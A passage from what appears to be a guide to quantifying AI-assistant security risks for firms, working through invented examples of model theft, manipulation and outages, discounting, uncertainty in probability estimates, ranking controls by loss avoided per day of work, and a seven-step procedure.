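The retailer owns very little that a copier could take. Its $4,000 expected loss from theft might represent a 4% chance of losing $100,000 because a competitor imitates its assistant. Theft would rank second only if the retailer had underestimated that expected loss more than twentyfold.

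If someone copied the legal-software firm's model, the firm would lose $1 million a year for three years. In today's money, that is $909,000 + $826,000 + $751,000, or about $2.49 million. With a 5% chance of a copy each year, the expected loss is $124,000 a year, which ranks theft just behind outages.

That order depends heavily on the 5% chance of theft. Theft passes outages if the chance reaches about 6% ($150,000 ÷ $2.49 million), and passes manipulation at about 9.7%. Theft would also move into second place if the chance stayed at 5% but the copy cost $1.21 million a year instead of $1 million.

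The developer has an 80% chance of losing $100 million a year for two years to model theft. Those losses are worth about $174 million today, so the expected loss is $139 million. Theft would remain the largest threat unless the chance was below about 11.5%, so the developer can be confident of the order even if its 80% estimate is much too high.

The delay has little effect in these examples. At a 10% discount rate, a loss two years away keeps 83% of its value. If the legal-software firm's losses began two years later than expected, the expected loss from theft would fall from $124,000 to $103,000. Halving the chance of theft would reduce it to $62,000, and a delay would have to last more than seven years to do the same.

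Slow harm therefore can't by itself justify ranking theft low, though this is a common argument. Theft ranks low for the retailer because it owns little, and high for the developer because a copy is both likely and very expensive. A higher discount rate would make little difference. At 20%, which might suit a firm short of cash, a loss two years away still keeps 69% of its value.

Discounting also applies to manipulation when the firm pays for an incident long after it happens. Air Canada received the tribunal's order fifteen months after its chatbot's mistake. At a 10% annual discount rate, a payment delayed that long has a present value of about 89% of the amount paid.

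An expected loss can also make a rare disaster look manageable. The legal-software firm's expected loss from theft is $124,000 a year, but in any given year it will probably lose nothing, with a 5% chance of losing $2.49 million. If a loss that size would bankrupt the firm, theft deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests. The table also leaves out harm to customers or strangers unless the firm has to pay for it.

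### How weak the probabilities are

*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* notes that established risk frameworks don't prescribe any one method for estimating how often losses occur or how large they are. A firm that carefully follows a recognised standard may therefore still have to choose its own method for producing its most important estimates.

A firm can sensibly start with past frequency. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies heavily on historic rates, incident reports and case studies, then has specialists review each scenario. Past frequency can work for manipulation if the firm keeps good logs, since it can count attempts and successes. It works poorly for copying, because undetected copies leave no record and the known campaigns targeted frontier models. The legal-software firm therefore has almost no basis for its 5%.

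Asking a language model for an estimate doesn't solve this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared probabilities from human experts with those from language models simulating experts. The two sets differed by no more than 6% on average and 15% at most. If those are percentage points, the average gap could be larger than the legal-software firm's entire estimate. The models were also less consistent than the experts, and their estimates sometimes had AI helping attackers less with a harder task than with an easier one. Agreement between people and models wouldn't prove that either was right, because the models were trained on what people wrote.

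A range is better than a single figure because it shows how uncertain the estimate is. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) gives an example in which someone corrupts the data behind a ranking system. It runs 1,000 simulations using low, likely and high values for each kind of loss. The annualised loss was $55,884, with a 10% chance of being below $30,743 and a 10% chance of being above $87,879. The top of that range is nearly three times the bottom. But the results depend on guessed inputs, and if the real loss lies outside those guesses, running more simulations won't help.

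If the legal-software firm thinks the chance of theft is between 2% and 12%, its expected loss from theft is between $50,000 and $298,000, so theft could rank first, second or third. The firm would do better to record that it doesn't know the order than to report $124,000 to its board as a finding. It can often choose its next control without knowing the order.

### Loss avoided for each day of work

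To decide what to do first, the firm can divide the loss each control avoids by the effort it requires. Nagaraja and Bahsi set out to compare defences in this way, but they grade each control's cost from 1 to 4. Those grades are only ranks, so a control at level 4 doesn't necessarily cost twice as much as one at level 2. Dividing a change in a CVSS score by such a grade would give a number with no clear meaning. The firm can avoid this problem by measuring effort in dollars or staff days.

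Suppose the legal-software firm is considering four controls. These figures are also invented:

| Control | Loss avoided in a year | Work | Loss avoided per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | $30,000 in runaway bills | 1 day | $30,000 |
| Log-ins and a limit for each customer | $50,000, by cutting the chance of theft from 5% to 3% | 5 days | $10,000 |
| Narrower tool permissions | $120,000, half the loss from manipulation | 20 days | $6,000 |
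| Human approval of risky actions | $60,000, half of what then remains | 150 days a year | $400 |

Manipulation is the firm's largest threat and theft its smallest, yet the control against theft comes before both controls against manipulation. The firm should still narrow the tool permissions, because doing so avoids the largest loss, but it should do the six days of quicker work first. That order delays the permissions work by six days, at an expected cost of about $2,000. Narrowing the permissions first would delay the other two controls by 20 days, at an expected cost of about $4,400.

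The difference is only $2,400, so the firm shouldn't spend a week debating the order. Deciding which controls are worth having matters more. If a day of staff time costs $500, human approval costs $75,000 a year and avoids a $60,000 loss. The firm could require approval only for the few actions that would do the most damage.

The uncertainty about theft also matters less here than it did in the ranking. If the chance of theft is 2%, and log-ins and limits remove the same two-fifths of it, they avoid about $4,000 of loss per day of work. If the chance is 12%, they avoid about $24,000. The firm would add them after the tool permissions in the first case and before them in the second, but they are well worth five days' work in both.

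### A short procedure

1. List what the firm owns and what its assistant can do. A firm that only rents a model can usually leave out model theft, but it should keep its system prompt, documents and API keys on the list. OWASP advises every firm to protect against resource exhaustion, whoever runs the model.
2. Describe each threat as a specific event with a victim and a cost, such as "a customer gets a refund for an order that was never placed". Severity scores can help to find events the firm has missed.
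3. Give a low, likely and high estimate of how often each event will happen and what it will cost. Discount any losses that arrive in later years.
4. Calculate how far each estimate would have to move to change the order. If a plausible error is enough, treat the threats as tied.
5. Pick out any loss that the firm could not survive, or that would fall mainly on other people. Decide separately whether to prevent it, insure against it or drop the feature that makes it possible.
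6. Divide the loss that each control avoids by the work it takes, and start with the highest result. Drop any control that costs more than it saves, unless step 5 requires it.
7. Recalculate after adding a control, since it may reduce the value of the next one. Start again from the first step before giving the assistant a new tool or tuning a model on private data.
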